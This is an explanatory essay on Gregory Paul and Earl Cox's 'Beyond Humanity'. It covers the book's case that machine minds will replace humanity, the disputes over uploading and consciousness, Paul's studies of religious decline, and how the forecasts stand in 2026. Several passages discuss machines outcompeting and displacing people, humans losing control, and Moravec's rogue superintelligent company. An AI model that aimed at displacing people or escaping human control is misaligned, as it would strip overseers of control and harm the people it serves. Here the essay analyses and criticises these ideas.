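# Gregory Paul's argument that machine minds will supersede humanity

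## Who is Gregory Paul, and what does "Beyond Humanity" argue?

*Beyond Humanity: CyberEvolution and Future Minds* (1996), by Gregory S. Paul and Earl D. Cox, argues that thinking machines will overtake people, probably within the lifetime of many of the book's first readers. Paul and Cox expect that biological humans will be unable to compete with these machines, and that people who want to survive will have to move their minds into machines. They call the whole process cyberevolution, the continuation of evolution through technology. Paul calls a conscious mind on artificial hardware a cybermind, whether engineers build it from scratch or copy it from a brain. Paul and Cox also expect the change to make traditional religion obsolete.

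Paul, born in 1954, is a freelance dinosaur researcher and illustrator with no formal degree in palaeontology. In the 1970s and 80s he studied informally at Johns Hopkins University under Robert Bakker, a palaeontologist who saw dinosaurs as active animals with a metabolism like that of mammals and birds. *Greg Paul's Dinosaurs*, Scientific American's review of his 2010 field guide, says that Paul learned to draw the animals from the skeleton outwards, working out the muscles from anatomy, and that he gave small dinosaurs feathers when some palaeontologists thought this unscientific. The dinosaurs in the film *Jurassic Park* follow his style, and he is credited on screen as a specialist. The same reviewer told readers to ignore Paul's classifications because he regroups species without giving reasons. Paul later turned to the sociology of religion and to theology, and Edge's short biography,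 *Gregory Paul*, lists a 2007 essay with Phil Zuckerman, "Why the Gods Are Not Winning".

Cox came from business software. His author profile, *Earl Cox*, describes three companies that applied fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth) and genetic algorithms (search that imitates natural selection) to practical problems. The first company dates from 1972. Charles River Media of Rockland, Massachusetts, published the book, which Open Library's entry, *Beyond humanity* (1996), lists at 487 pages. The science fiction magazine *Analog* reviewed it in Easton's *Beyond Humanity* (1997), and the website Nanotechnology Now put it on a reading list.

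### The argument in six steps

The steps below follow Paul (2015), *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?*, an essay for the website Edge that restates the case and opens with its premises in order. They also draw on published extracts from the book, not its full text. One extract, from chapter 1, comes from the publisher's announcement, which Enigl (1996), in *FWD*, relayed to a mailing list. Others come from Charles Rubin's critical 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*.

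1. Minds are wholly physical. In chapter 1 Paul and Cox hold that conscious thought is "exclusively natural and physical in origin and nature". The familiar evidence that drugs and injuries change how people think does not get them this far, since a believer in souls can accept all of it. They need the stronger claim that once the physical facts are in place, nothing about the mind remains to be added.

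2. What is physical can be understood and copied. Here two further premises come in. Investigators must be able to find the workings that matter, and those workings must run on other materials. The second premise is substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on its material. Physicalism alone does not deliver it. Digestion is wholly physical too, and nobody expects a computer model of a stomach to digest lunch.

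3. Technology evolves far faster than biology. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a sense of the gap in a talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), where he reckoned that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. That is a doubling about every two years, or roughly 5,600-fold in a human generation of 25 years, in which natural selection can do very little to a slow-breeding species. But a rate is not a destination. The growth has to last until machines match a brain, and faster calculation has to turn into better thinking.

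4. Computing, neuroscience and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) advance together. Paul and Cox expect the combination to matter more than any evolutionary development since the origin of life. How much combining the argument needs depends on the route. To copy an existing brain, engineers would need instruments fine enough to read it, a theory of what to read, and hardware to run the result. A mind built from scratch might need only the hardware and the right programs. Moravec thought that imitating nervous systems would be very slow and put his hopes in adding abilities to robots a few at a time. So machine minds could arrive long before anyone can copy a person.

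5. Machine minds outcompete human ones. Paul writes that human brains will become obsolete and "unable to compete with the new mental uberpowers". This takes superintelligence, a machine mind that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. It also takes a contest, in which people and machines want the same things and there is not enough for both.

6. People can survive only by uploading, that is, by copying or transferring their minds from brain to machine. In a line that The New Atlantis reprints, Paul and Cox promise that humanity would lose "only its physical existence as a biological life form". For that to be true, the copy of a person has to be that person and not somebody new with the same memories. Substrate independence does not settle the matter. A scanner that left the original brain unharmed would produce two conscious people, and it is hard to see how both could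 be the one who walked in.

Paul acknowledges that his argument is conditional. He says at the outset that his 2015 discussion "presumes" physical minds and other substrates, and he does not argue for either there. He adds that if the technology never works, superminds will never be a problem or a benefit.

### What Moravec had already said, and what evolution adds

Most of these steps were in print before Paul and Cox wrote. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) described a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". It also set out the theory of identity that uploading requires, in which a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, not the machinery underneath: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved." The New Atlantis quotes both passages. Fernhout encountered this attitude before the book appeared. In *Will Mind Children Make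 People Obsolete?*, written around 1992, he recalls nine months in Moravec's laboratory in 1986, where a staff researcher told him forcefully that intelligent robots would replace humans in about fifty years. The researcher thought this was good, which scared Fernhout.

Paul and Cox present intelligent machines as humanity's competitors in an ecosystem, whereas Moravec had presented them as its children. In *Beyond Humanity*, the successor is "a better and more competitive organism" that crowds people out of their "niche on Earth", meaning the resources and conditions by which a species lives. People have less reason to hope for tenderness from a competitor than from a child. The blurb that the Secular Policy Institute carries for the book also uses an evolutionary framing, in which Darwin recognised evolutionary change but did not see how far the evolution of technology would alter minds.

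Paul's other biological idea is that species come and go. Paul, who studies extinct animals, calls trying to keep humans much as they are a "static conservation project" that runs against how evolution works. He sees no reason in advance to think *Homo sapiens* deserves exceptional protection.

Turnover makes it likely that humanity will end some day, but it doesn't show when or why. Competition would explain why, but the fossil record does not show that newcomers generally win by being better. The best-known counterexample comes from Paul's own subject, dinosaurs. Mammals lived alongside them for more than 100 million years without displacing them, and spread into the roles of large land animals only after the mass extinction 66 million years ago.

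### Does a mind need a living body?

Substrate independence is the most disputed premise today. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, challenges it by arguing against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the English-language prize in the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition, he argues that brains lack the separation between software and hardware that engineers built into computers so that a program does the same thing on any suitable machine. Nothing in natural selection favoured this separation, and maintaining it costs energy. Signalling in a brain is bound up with chemistry and with each cell's constant rebuilding of itself (autopoiesis), so it is difficult and probably impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is. Brains also depend on time in a way that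 algorithms do not, because an algorithm stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps, while a living cell has to hold off decay continuously.

Seth uses this against a thought experiment usually associated with the philosopher David Chalmers, in which chips with exactly the same inputs and outputs replace a brain's neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. Behaviour never changes, and it would be odd if consciousness vanished somewhere along the way. Seth replies that even the first swap fails. The neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons fire apparently to clear waste products of their own metabolism, so a perfect substitute would need a metabolism too.

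This example seems less decisive than Seth suggests. If what affects the neighbouring cells is when the spikes arrive, a chip could keep a running estimate of the waste a real neuron would have built up and fire at the right times without producing any waste. No one knows whether such estimates could be good enough across a whole brain, but the example doesn't show that this is impossible.

However, Seth does not have to prove that consciousness requires life. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of the dispute, reports his point that functionalism is a claim about what is sufficient for consciousness, while his own position, biological naturalism, is a claim about what is necessary. If functionalism is false, that is very likely enough to rule out consciousness in digital silicon, even if life is not necessary for consciousness.

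The most direct reply, from Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, concerns which versions of biological naturalism can be tested. Suppose that living tissue matters in itself, even though a machine could match all of the brain's information processing. Suppose also that a crucial part of a patient's brain is replaced with an equivalent chip. Because the processing is the same, the patient behaves as before and still insists on being conscious. Experimental tests of consciousness all ultimately rely on such behaviour and reports, so no experiment could show that anything had been lost. There is a partial precedent for this case in a blind patient in whom researchers evoked simple visual experiences through electrodes in the visual cortex. They know it worked because the patient told them.

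Another possibility is that living tissue matters because it can process information in ways that chips cannot. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that this version is testable, but its defenders must show that the same feature is both unique to biology and crucial to consciousness. They find no proposal that has done both. For instance, experiments link consciousness to the way neurons integrate signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine could not do the equivalent. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, is more sympathetic to Seth's programme but still doubts that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living systems.

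If no experiment could reveal that the patient with the chip had lost consciousness, none could confirm that the patient had kept it either, and Klatzmann and Doerig grant that the untestable view might be true. Substrate independence therefore remains a presumption, as Paul called it in 2015. His version requires only that minds can run on something other than "neurological meat", and Seth allows in his academic article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. The objection is strongest against the route Paul had in mind, ordinary "information processing technology".

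Much of the cyberevolution argument would survive even if Seth were right. Seth holds that intelligence is about doing and consciousness is about being, and competition depends on doing. A machine with no inner life could still outthink people, outbid them and replace them. But uploading, the only escape Paul offers human minds, would fail, because the copy in the machine would talk like the person but feel nothing.

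### From more capable to replacing

A rival that thinks better than people do will not necessarily displace them. In ecology, one species drives out another when both depend on the same limited resources, and in the Lotka–Volterra model, the textbook model of competition, the outcome depends on how much they compete for those resources. Let *H* be the number of people the Earth could support without machines, *M* the number of machines it could support without people, and *a* the number of people whose place each machine takes. Once there are *M* machines, a small human population shrinks if *a* × *M* is greater than *H* and grows if it is less.

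Intelligence is not part of the condition, so it can matter only by raising the number of machines or changing how much room each one takes. If *a* is zero, machines crowd nobody out, however intelligent they are. If *a* is small, enough machines still could. For example, if each machine took a thousandth of a person's room, more than ten trillion of them would leave no space for people on a planet fit for ten billion. So the niche argument can work, but it needs a further premise about land, energy and materials, which does not follow from the machines' superior thinking.

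Paul's remarks are mixed on whether machines would crowd people out. He dismisses the fear that machines will enslave people, because human labour is too inefficient to be worth having. He also hopes that once intelligence leaves billions of human bodies, the biosphere can return to its "prehuman vitality". But machines that use few enough resources for the biosphere to recover would presumably leave room for some people too, and machines that use enough to crowd people out would also damage the forests. Paul can escape this difficulty if everyone uploads willingly, but then people would have left their bodies by choice rather than been outcompeted.

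Even Moravec described how coexistence might work. In his 1994 talk, he expected robots to surpass humanity in mind and body within about fifty years, with humans still living beside them. Robots take over the work, while human voters tax the robot companies and pay themselves a pension from an ever earlier age. Moravec called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Because the companies earn most of their income from human customers, only those that devise something people want stay in business. Humans are therefore the environment to which the machines must adapt, even though they are no match for the machines as thinkers.

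The arrangement depends on law and force. Moravec's robots cannot vote, and their makers design them to enjoy serving and build corporate law directly into their software. He allowed that accident or malice could still produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence, which the law-abiding ones would have to suppress. He also did not think the retirement would be the final stage, since he expected intelligent machinery eventually to turn raw matter into thought. On this view, whether more capable machines replace people depends on whether people keep control of the rules and resources the machines need. Paul thinks they will not, because humanity as a whole "is not really in charge of the situation".

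## Why did Paul expect machine minds to end religion?

*Beyond Humanity* offers its readers life after death. In the extract Enigl relayed, Paul and Cox write that the mind's processes "can be replicated for the purposes of personal immortality". Their publisher promised an "often irreverent" look at the future of religion.

Christianity, Islam and many other religions promise that people will outlive their bodies, and many believers think an immaterial soul survives. Paul reasoned that if minds are physical, there is no such soul, and if engineers can also copy minds into machines, people can outlive their bodies without one. Believers would then have less reason to think the religious promise is true and less need for it.

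Paul's argument conflates three independent claims: that machine minds would refute religious doctrine, that they would compete with religion by providing what it provides, and that they would have no religion themselves.

### Refuting religion, competing with it and doing without it

A conscious machine would disprove the belief that only a human soul can think, but religion can survive that. Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, considered this objection to machine thought in 1950 and replied that an omnipotent God could give a machine a soul. A conscious machine would also do little to challenge people who already find something sacred in rocks and trees. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, describes Shinto priests performing rituals when Japanese factories brought in their early industrial robots. He also quotes the roboticist Masahiro Mori, who held that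 robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood, but denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious.

Uploading could compete with religion without anyone changing their mind about souls. Paul later gave medicine as an example of such competition. Doctors can now cure a child of a massive bacterial infection, where parents could once do little but pray. Uploading would extend this to death itself. But an upload lives only as long as somebody keeps the hardware running, so uploading offers a very long life, not the eternal life with God that Christians hope for. Many Buddhists hope to escape the cycle of rebirth, so for them more life of the same kind is the problem.

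Physicalism doesn't imply that machine minds would be atheists. Uploading is supposed to preserve a person's memories and convictions, so the copy of a devout Catholic should also be a devout Catholic. A mind built from scratch might be different, but it would know that it had makers and could wonder who made them. In *Digital Theology*, Steinhart (2012) explores the simulation hypothesis, on which our universe is running on an enormous computer. People who believe this have a reason to behave well, in case the simulators reward them with an afterlife in the simulators' world. The simulators have the same reason, since they may be simulated too. A machine mind could plausibly take such thoughts more seriously than people do.

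### Paul's later theory of why people stop believing

In the 2000s Paul set out to measure religious decline, and he arrived at a different cause for it. In *Cross-national correlations of quantifiable societal health with popular religiosity and secularism*, Paul (2005) compared 17 prosperous democracies, plus Portugal. He plotted survey figures on belief in God, religious attendance, prayer, Bible literalism and acceptance of evolution against homicide, youth suicide, child mortality, life expectancy, sexually transmitted infections, and teenage pregnancy and abortion. The more religious countries generally did worse, and the United States almost always did worst. Youth suicide showed no clear relationship with religiosity. Paul ran no regressions and said he was not trying to establish cause and effect.

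Critics objected to the study's method. Gerson Moreno-Riaño, Mark Caleb Smith and Thomas Mach replied in the same journal in 2006 that the method could not support any conclusive statement about Paul's hypotheses. Lynn Johnson (2005), commenting on a mailing list, called the study "amazingly silly", partly on the grounds that America is a special case that nobody should compare with other countries.

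Paul's second study, *The Chronic Dependence of Popular Religiosity upon Dysfunctional Psychosociological Conditions* (2009), lets readers check that last complaint. Paul combined 25 indicators, now including income, inequality, poverty, divorce and working hours, into a scale of social success from 0 to 10. He combined seven measures of religious belief and practice into a second scale, on which 10 is the most secular. The United States scored 2.9 for success and 0.9 for secularism. He calculated how each indicator correlated with secularism across the 17 countries, with and without the United States.

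| Correlation with secularism | With US | Without US | Countries, including US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall social success | 0.71 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Deaths of children under five | −0.84 | −0.75 | 17 |
| Income inequality | −0.81 | −0.71 | 17 |
| Homicide | −0.61 | −0.26 | 17 |
| Divorce | 0.30 | 0.64 | 17 |
| Teenage abortion | −0.94 | −0.83 | 8 |
| Teenage syphilis | −0.89 | 0.21 | 6 |

Johnson is right about homicide, where Paul accepts that the United States produces the whole correlation, and about syphilis, where the correlation changes sign. The pattern still holds for child mortality and inequality. The overall correlation of 0.53 is uncertain because it rests on only 16 countries. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.81, and that assumes Sweden, Norway and Denmark are independent cases, which they are not. The secularism scale also fits some countries better than others.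 It includes Bible literalism, which has little relevance in Japan, and Geraci cites research suggesting that many Japanese people take part in religious life without calling it religion.

Paul responded in detail to one critic, the sociologist Gary Jensen. By Paul's account, Jensen had confirmed his basic result for homicide but wanted him to include alcohol consumption and suicide at all ages. Paul added both, and found that suicide at all ages was somewhat more common in the secular countries. He refused to add non-lethal crime because countries record it so differently. Australia and Sweden report about six times as many assaults per head as Canada and France, which he finds hard to believe.

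Paul, building on work by the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart, argues that people drift away from religion when they feel secure. Those who can count on a job, a doctor and a pension feel little need for a supernatural protector. Paul thinks conservative religion also makes conditions worse by opposing welfare programmes, but he considers this the weaker effect.

Paul's later work is hard to reconcile with the 1996 argument. Paul and Zuckerman's *Why the Gods Are Not Winning* (2007) includes fear of death among the motives that are "not critical" to mass faith, because hundreds of millions of people have "freely accepted being nonreligious mortals". In 2009 Paul added that the French, Swedes and Japanese gave up religion although they are as mortal as religious Americans. If he is right, machine immortality would meet a need that was never the main reason people were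 religious.

The two theories can make opposite predictions. Suppose that machines take most people's jobs and governments do little to replace the lost income. Religion should then fade as the machines improve, according to the 1996 theory, but the later theory implies that it should revive because people's lives have become insecure. Paul can partly reconcile the two, since he allows that fear of death matters where living conditions are bad enough. Uploading might then tempt believers in poor countries, but they are the least likely to be able to afford it.

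Discover's *Why the gods will not be defeated*, a reply to the 2007 essay, doubts that religion is so shallow and holds that it arises naturally from the interaction of human societies and human cognition. Paul answers that nobody abandons language when life gets comfortable, whereas whole nations have abandoned worship within a few decades. This is a good argument that religion is less fixed than language, but it does not show that people lose the tendency toward religion when they stop going to church.

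### The argument from the deaths of children

Paul also attacked religious doctrine directly. In *Theodicy's Problem*, a 2007 paper in *Philosophy & Theology*, he estimates that about 100 billion people have been born and that at least 50 billion of them died before maturity. Disease killed most of those who died young, and malaria alone killed perhaps 20 billion. People caused only a small fraction of these deaths, so human wickedness can't explain them.

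Paul uses the numbers against two Christian defences of a good God. One is that God permits suffering so that people can freely choose whether to accept him. The other, associated with the theologian John Hick, is that a hard world forms character. A child who dies of malaria at two has neither made that choice nor developed character. If God admits such children to heaven, heaven does not require a free choice on earth, and most of the people there never made one. If God excludes them, he is punishing them for dying young.

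The figure is too large for believers to treat these children as rare exceptions to a plan that works for most people. They can still reply that God lets the children grow up and choose after death. But if a soul can mature in heaven without malaria, it is hard to see why anyone needed malaria on earth. Believers could more safely reply that humans should not expect to understand God's reasons, but then they could no longer claim to know what suffering is for.

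Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only a creator who is both good and powerful. In a later paper on what he calls the "Megadisasters of the Innocents", Paul grants that science cannot firmly disprove other kinds of creator. He also uses these child deaths in his 2015 Edge essay to support the case for artificial successors. He says there that disease killed about half of all children ever born, and treats this as a sign of how badly "designed" humans are.

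By Paul's own account, though, few people leave religion because of arguments like this. He describes mass unbelief as casual, and most of the secular Europeans Zuckerman interviewed hardly thought about God. If so, a thinking machine that refuted some doctrine about souls would probably not lead many people to leave either.

### Machine immortality as a new religion

Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, makes the most serious objection to the idea that machines will end religion. He thinks the promise of machine immortality, which he calls Apocalyptic AI, is itself religious. Like ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, it describes a change that is close, certain and good. In apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation, God will overthrow a corrupt world, found a perfect kingdom and give the faithful glorified bodies to live in forever. In the books of Moravec and the inventor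 Ray Kurzweil, evolution will overcome the limits of the body, open up a new world in cyberspace and let people live there forever as software, with the dead brought back as simulations.

Geraci's main examples are Moravec and Kurzweil, but Paul fits the pattern well. He and Cox expected the change within many readers' lifetimes, and in 2015 he wrote that the machines will take over "whether we like it or not". Steinhart cites *Beyond Humanity* for a technological utopia that he compares to the Christian millennium. He regards these ideas as a distinctive religious system that could compete with others, even though most of its adherents are atheists.

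A few people have openly drawn the religious conclusion. Steinhart lists three groups that call themselves religious: the Terasem Movement, the Society for Universal Immortalism and the Mormon Transhumanist Association. The blog post *super technology and a possible renaissance of religion* (2012) discusses Giulio Prisco, who wrote an article called "Yes, I am a believer". Prisco is a transhumanist, someone who wants to overcome human limits through technology. These are small beginnings, but the opposite of what Paul and Cox led readers to expect.

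It is less clear that the pattern comes from Christianity. Sherbert (2024) argues that transhumanism is Christian ideology that survives in secular form. But the wish to escape death is much older than Christianity. ISCAST's *Humanity 2.0?* (2025), a Christian discussion paper, starts its history of the quest for immortality with the Epic of Gilgamesh, which predates every Jewish and Christian apocalypse. Two groups who want to live forever may well tell similar stories. Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence of a Christian origin, because a different religious background there goes with a different way of thinking about robots.

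Scholars also disagree about how these writers regard the body. Geraci says they treat it as a hindrance to the mind, and Burdett and Leung find in *The Machine in the Ghost* that transhumanism devalues physical existence. Steinhart replies that these writers reject any separation of mind from body and want better bodies. Paul, who writes of "neurological meat", sounds more like the writers Geraci describes.

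This undermines the claim that religion itself would end. Existing churches could still disappear, since a new faith could replace the old ones. The forecasts could also still be true, and Geraci sets their accuracy aside.

Religious writers reply more simply that uploading won't work. An opinion piece in Mind Matters (2022) says that people are "embodied souls" and that no digital technology can replicate a person. This denies Paul's physicalist premise without refuting it, so it gives him no reason to change his mind. But whether uploading can draw people away from religion depends on what they believe. Those who think it leaves the soul behind will not see it as a substitute for heaven, even if uploaded people say they are happy.

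### What has happened to religious affiliation

Religion has declined since 1996, though unevenly. According to Pew Research Center's 2025 report on the global religious landscape, Christians fell from 30.6% to 28.8% of the world's population between 2010 and 2020. People with no religion rose from 23.3% to 24.2%, and Muslims grew faster, to 25.6%. About three-quarters of people still identified with a religion in 2020. In the United States, Christians fell from 78% of adults in 2007 to 62% in 2023–24 in Pew's surveys, while the unaffiliated rose from 16% to 29%.

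These figures can't confirm that machines are the cause, because the decline began long before there were capable machines. Paul and Zuckerman quote estimates from the *World Christian Encyclopedia* that the number of nonreligious people rose from 3.2 million in 1900 to 697 million in 1970. Communist governments that suppressed religion account for much of this rise, but church attendance in Western Europe also collapsed in the decades after the Second World War. The same causes could still be driving people out of church now.

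The recent American figures do not support the 1996 theory either. Most of the fall in the Christian share came before 2019, and the share has been roughly level since, including during the first years of general chatbot use. But a few years is a short time for religious change, and the immortality that was supposed to compete with heaven is not yet available. The figures also fit poorly with Paul's later theory, because Americans left Christianity quickly during a period that included a financial crisis and persistently high inequality.

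A better test is whether religion declines faster where people have more contact with machines. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues tried this in *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines* (2023), using data on more than three million people. They found steeper declines in countries, metropolitan regions and individuals with more exposure to robots and AI, even after allowing for wealth and other technologies. Something they did not measure could still have caused both trends. If the effect is real, it supports the idea that technology competes with religion, but it comes from industrial robots and workplace software, so it doesn't show how people would respond to machines that offered eternal life.

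## What did the book forecast, and how do the forecasts stand in 2026?

Paul and Cox gave no year for their main forecast. In the announcement that Enigl relayed, their publisher said that machines would "probably" replace human intelligence "within the lifespan of many who are alive today". It also described a time when brains are "down loaded into receptacles" and human minds mingle directly inside computer systems, which it called the "ultimate Internet". In chapter 1, Paul and Cox add that the next century will be unlike any forecast so far. When Paul restated the case in 2015, he still gave no date and said that the technologies for making conscious machines were "not on hand".

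Lifespans set a rough deadline for the forecast. Someone aged 20 in 1996 who lives to 80 will die in 2056, and a baby born in 1996 who lives as long will die in 2076, so the forecast has between thirty and fifty years left. It is also hard to prove wrong, because Paul and Cox's publisher allowed up to eighty years, said only "probably", and did not specify what would count as replacement.

### What other forecasters expected

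Some of their contemporaries made riskier forecasts. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years already, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He was extrapolating from computer hardware, but he expected many false starts in the software, which he thought would probably arrive only once machines were substantially more powerful than brains. He also described a way he could be wrong, in which hardware would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but total computing power kept rising as chipmakers added processors that work in parallel.

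In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) expected robots to surpass people in about fifty years, or around 2045. He compared the retina with computer vision programs and estimated that the retina does the equivalent of a billion computations per second. He estimated that a whole brain would need ten thousand times as much, or about a million personal computers of the day. If computing improves a thousandfold every twenty years, a personal computer would match the power of a brain after forty years, in 2035. He then described four generations of robots, one per decade.

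| Decade | Millions of instructions per second | Comparable brain | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General-purpose perception and movement |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from good and bad results |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

Earlier forecasts of this kind have a poor record. *Timeline of AI timelines* includes two from 1965. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

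Paul and Cox's expectations were ordinary compared with a larger sample of forecasts. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 public predictions of human-level AI, edited from a collection commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The median of the first years in which forecasters thought such AI more likely than not is 2037, and the median of the last years in which they thought it unlikely is 2033. Forecasters before 2000 put human-level AI about as far ahead as later forecasters did. The median wait was thirty years, so a typical forecaster in 1996 would have named 2026.

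If forecasters always say thirty years, their forecasts contain little information about when AI will arrive, but AI Impacts points out that most of the predictions fell within twenty years of one another, so their similarity isn't surprising. It also tested whether futurists tend to predict that AI will arrive just within their own lifetimes. If they did, older forecasters would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was almost exactly zero (−0.017). A different bias seems more likely, because people who volunteered predictions in public tended to name dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, perhaps because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. Paul and Cox made their predictions in a book they were selling, so they belong with the volunteers.

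### Machines at mental work

This part of the forecast has gone best. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, which is the time a skilled human would need for a task that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in autumn 2028. However, the tasks are largely software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, which most jobs lack. Most jobs also require a success rate well above half.

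In a more striking example from mathematics, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

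Neither result amounts to superintelligence, but some forecasters think it is close. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If that happens, Paul and Cox's 20-year-old of 1996 will be about 51. But the update sharply shortened the group's earlier forecasts, and a later one could lengthen them again. The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Previously, even its forecaster with the earliest estimate gave only even odds of such AI arriving before 2029.

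Progress in machines' mental ability is well ahead of what a forecast for 2056 or 2076 required, and Vinge's narrower forecast period has not yet ended. But Paul and Cox forecast that machines would replace humanity, which requires more than superior thinking.

### Robots in the physical world

The computing power that Moravec forecast for the 2030s appears to have arrived about a decade early. His human-scale robots of that decade needed 30 trillion instructions per second. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers that Nvidia released in 2022, performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, though the two units are not quite the same.

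The robots he forecast are late, however. He expected a first generation of universal robots in the 2000s. One machine would be able to clean a house, weed a lawn or assemble other robots, depending on the program its owner installed. The second generation would be put to work everywhere and might become the largest industry on Earth. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, roughly one for every 1,700 people, and most of them did narrow jobs in factories. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

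Driverless cars are the best evidence in favor of Moravec's forecast. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers through several American cities without a driver. But a driverless car does only one job, and Moravec forecast machines that could do nearly all of them.

Moravec had partly foreseen the difficulty. He observed that playing chess was easier for computers than picking up a chess piece, and explained that sight and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old. But he still expected robots to gain the skills of reptiles, mammals and primates before they reasoned like people. Instead, machines were proving theorems at the frontier of mathematics before any robot could match the overall physical ability of a mouse.

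### Mapped brains and mingled minds

Uploading has much further to go. The route Charles Rubin described in The New Atlantis begins with mapping a brain synapse by synapse. By the end of 2025, the largest adult brain researchers had completely mapped this way was a fruit fly's. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) traced its 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many.

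In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons. From the worm to the fly, the largest wiring diagram doubled in size about every 4.3 years. A human brain is another 19 doublings away, which at that rate would take until roughly 2107, thirty years after the end of the longest window that lifespans allow. To finish by 2076, researchers would have to double the size every 2.7 years. This could happen, because two points make a weak trend and AI already does much of the tracing.

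A map of a brain's wiring also does not amount to a mind yet. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a working simulation built from the fly's wiring. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted neurons that help the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This is impressive for a model that treats every neuron as the same simple unit. However, the model leaves out hormones and learning, and a copy that could not learn would preserve a person poorly. The imaging method also destroys the brain, because microscopists cut the fly's brain into about 7,000 slices.

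Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Lu and colleagues (2024) simulated 86 billion neurons at once in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*. They had to estimate the wiring from brain scans, which show bundles of fibres but not individual synapses, so the simulation is the size of a human brain but does not copy any particular person's.

Minds have mingled through computers only in a very limited sense. *BrainNet* (Jiang et al., 2019) connected the brains of three people playing a game like Tetris, letting them communicate directly, one yes or no at a time. Two of them could see where the falling block had to go, and a computer read from their brain waves whether they wanted to rotate it. The computer passed each decision to the third player as a magnetic pulse, which produced a flash of light if the advice was to rotate the block.

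Medical implants have done better. Vinge suggested in 1993 that even a slow link into the brain would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus. Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute. But her implant does not merge her consciousness with anyone else's, and nobody has shown how to do that.

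### Nanotechnology

In the 1990s, writers about the future usually used "nanotechnology" to mean something very ambitious. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised the idea of assemblers, machines that could build almost any structure molecule by molecule. The story that Rubin reconstructs from Moravec, Paul and similar writers ends with machines remaking the world at the atomic level.

By the end of 2025 nobody had built an assembler. David Leigh's laboratory in Manchester came closer than most in 2017, when it reported a molecular machine that chemists could program to make any one of four versions of the same molecule. The goal is not absurd, since ribosomes in living cells assemble complicated proteins from instructions. But cells work with a limited set of materials in warm water, so they do not show that a general assembler is possible. Of the three technologies that Paul and Cox expected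 to combine, this one has progressed least towards what they needed.

### A different route to machine intelligence

Engineers built today's leading AI systems with almost no help from brain mapping or assemblers. They start with an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its design is loosely based on neurons but not copied from a brain. Engineers train the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. Further training rewards the system for useful answers and correct solutions.

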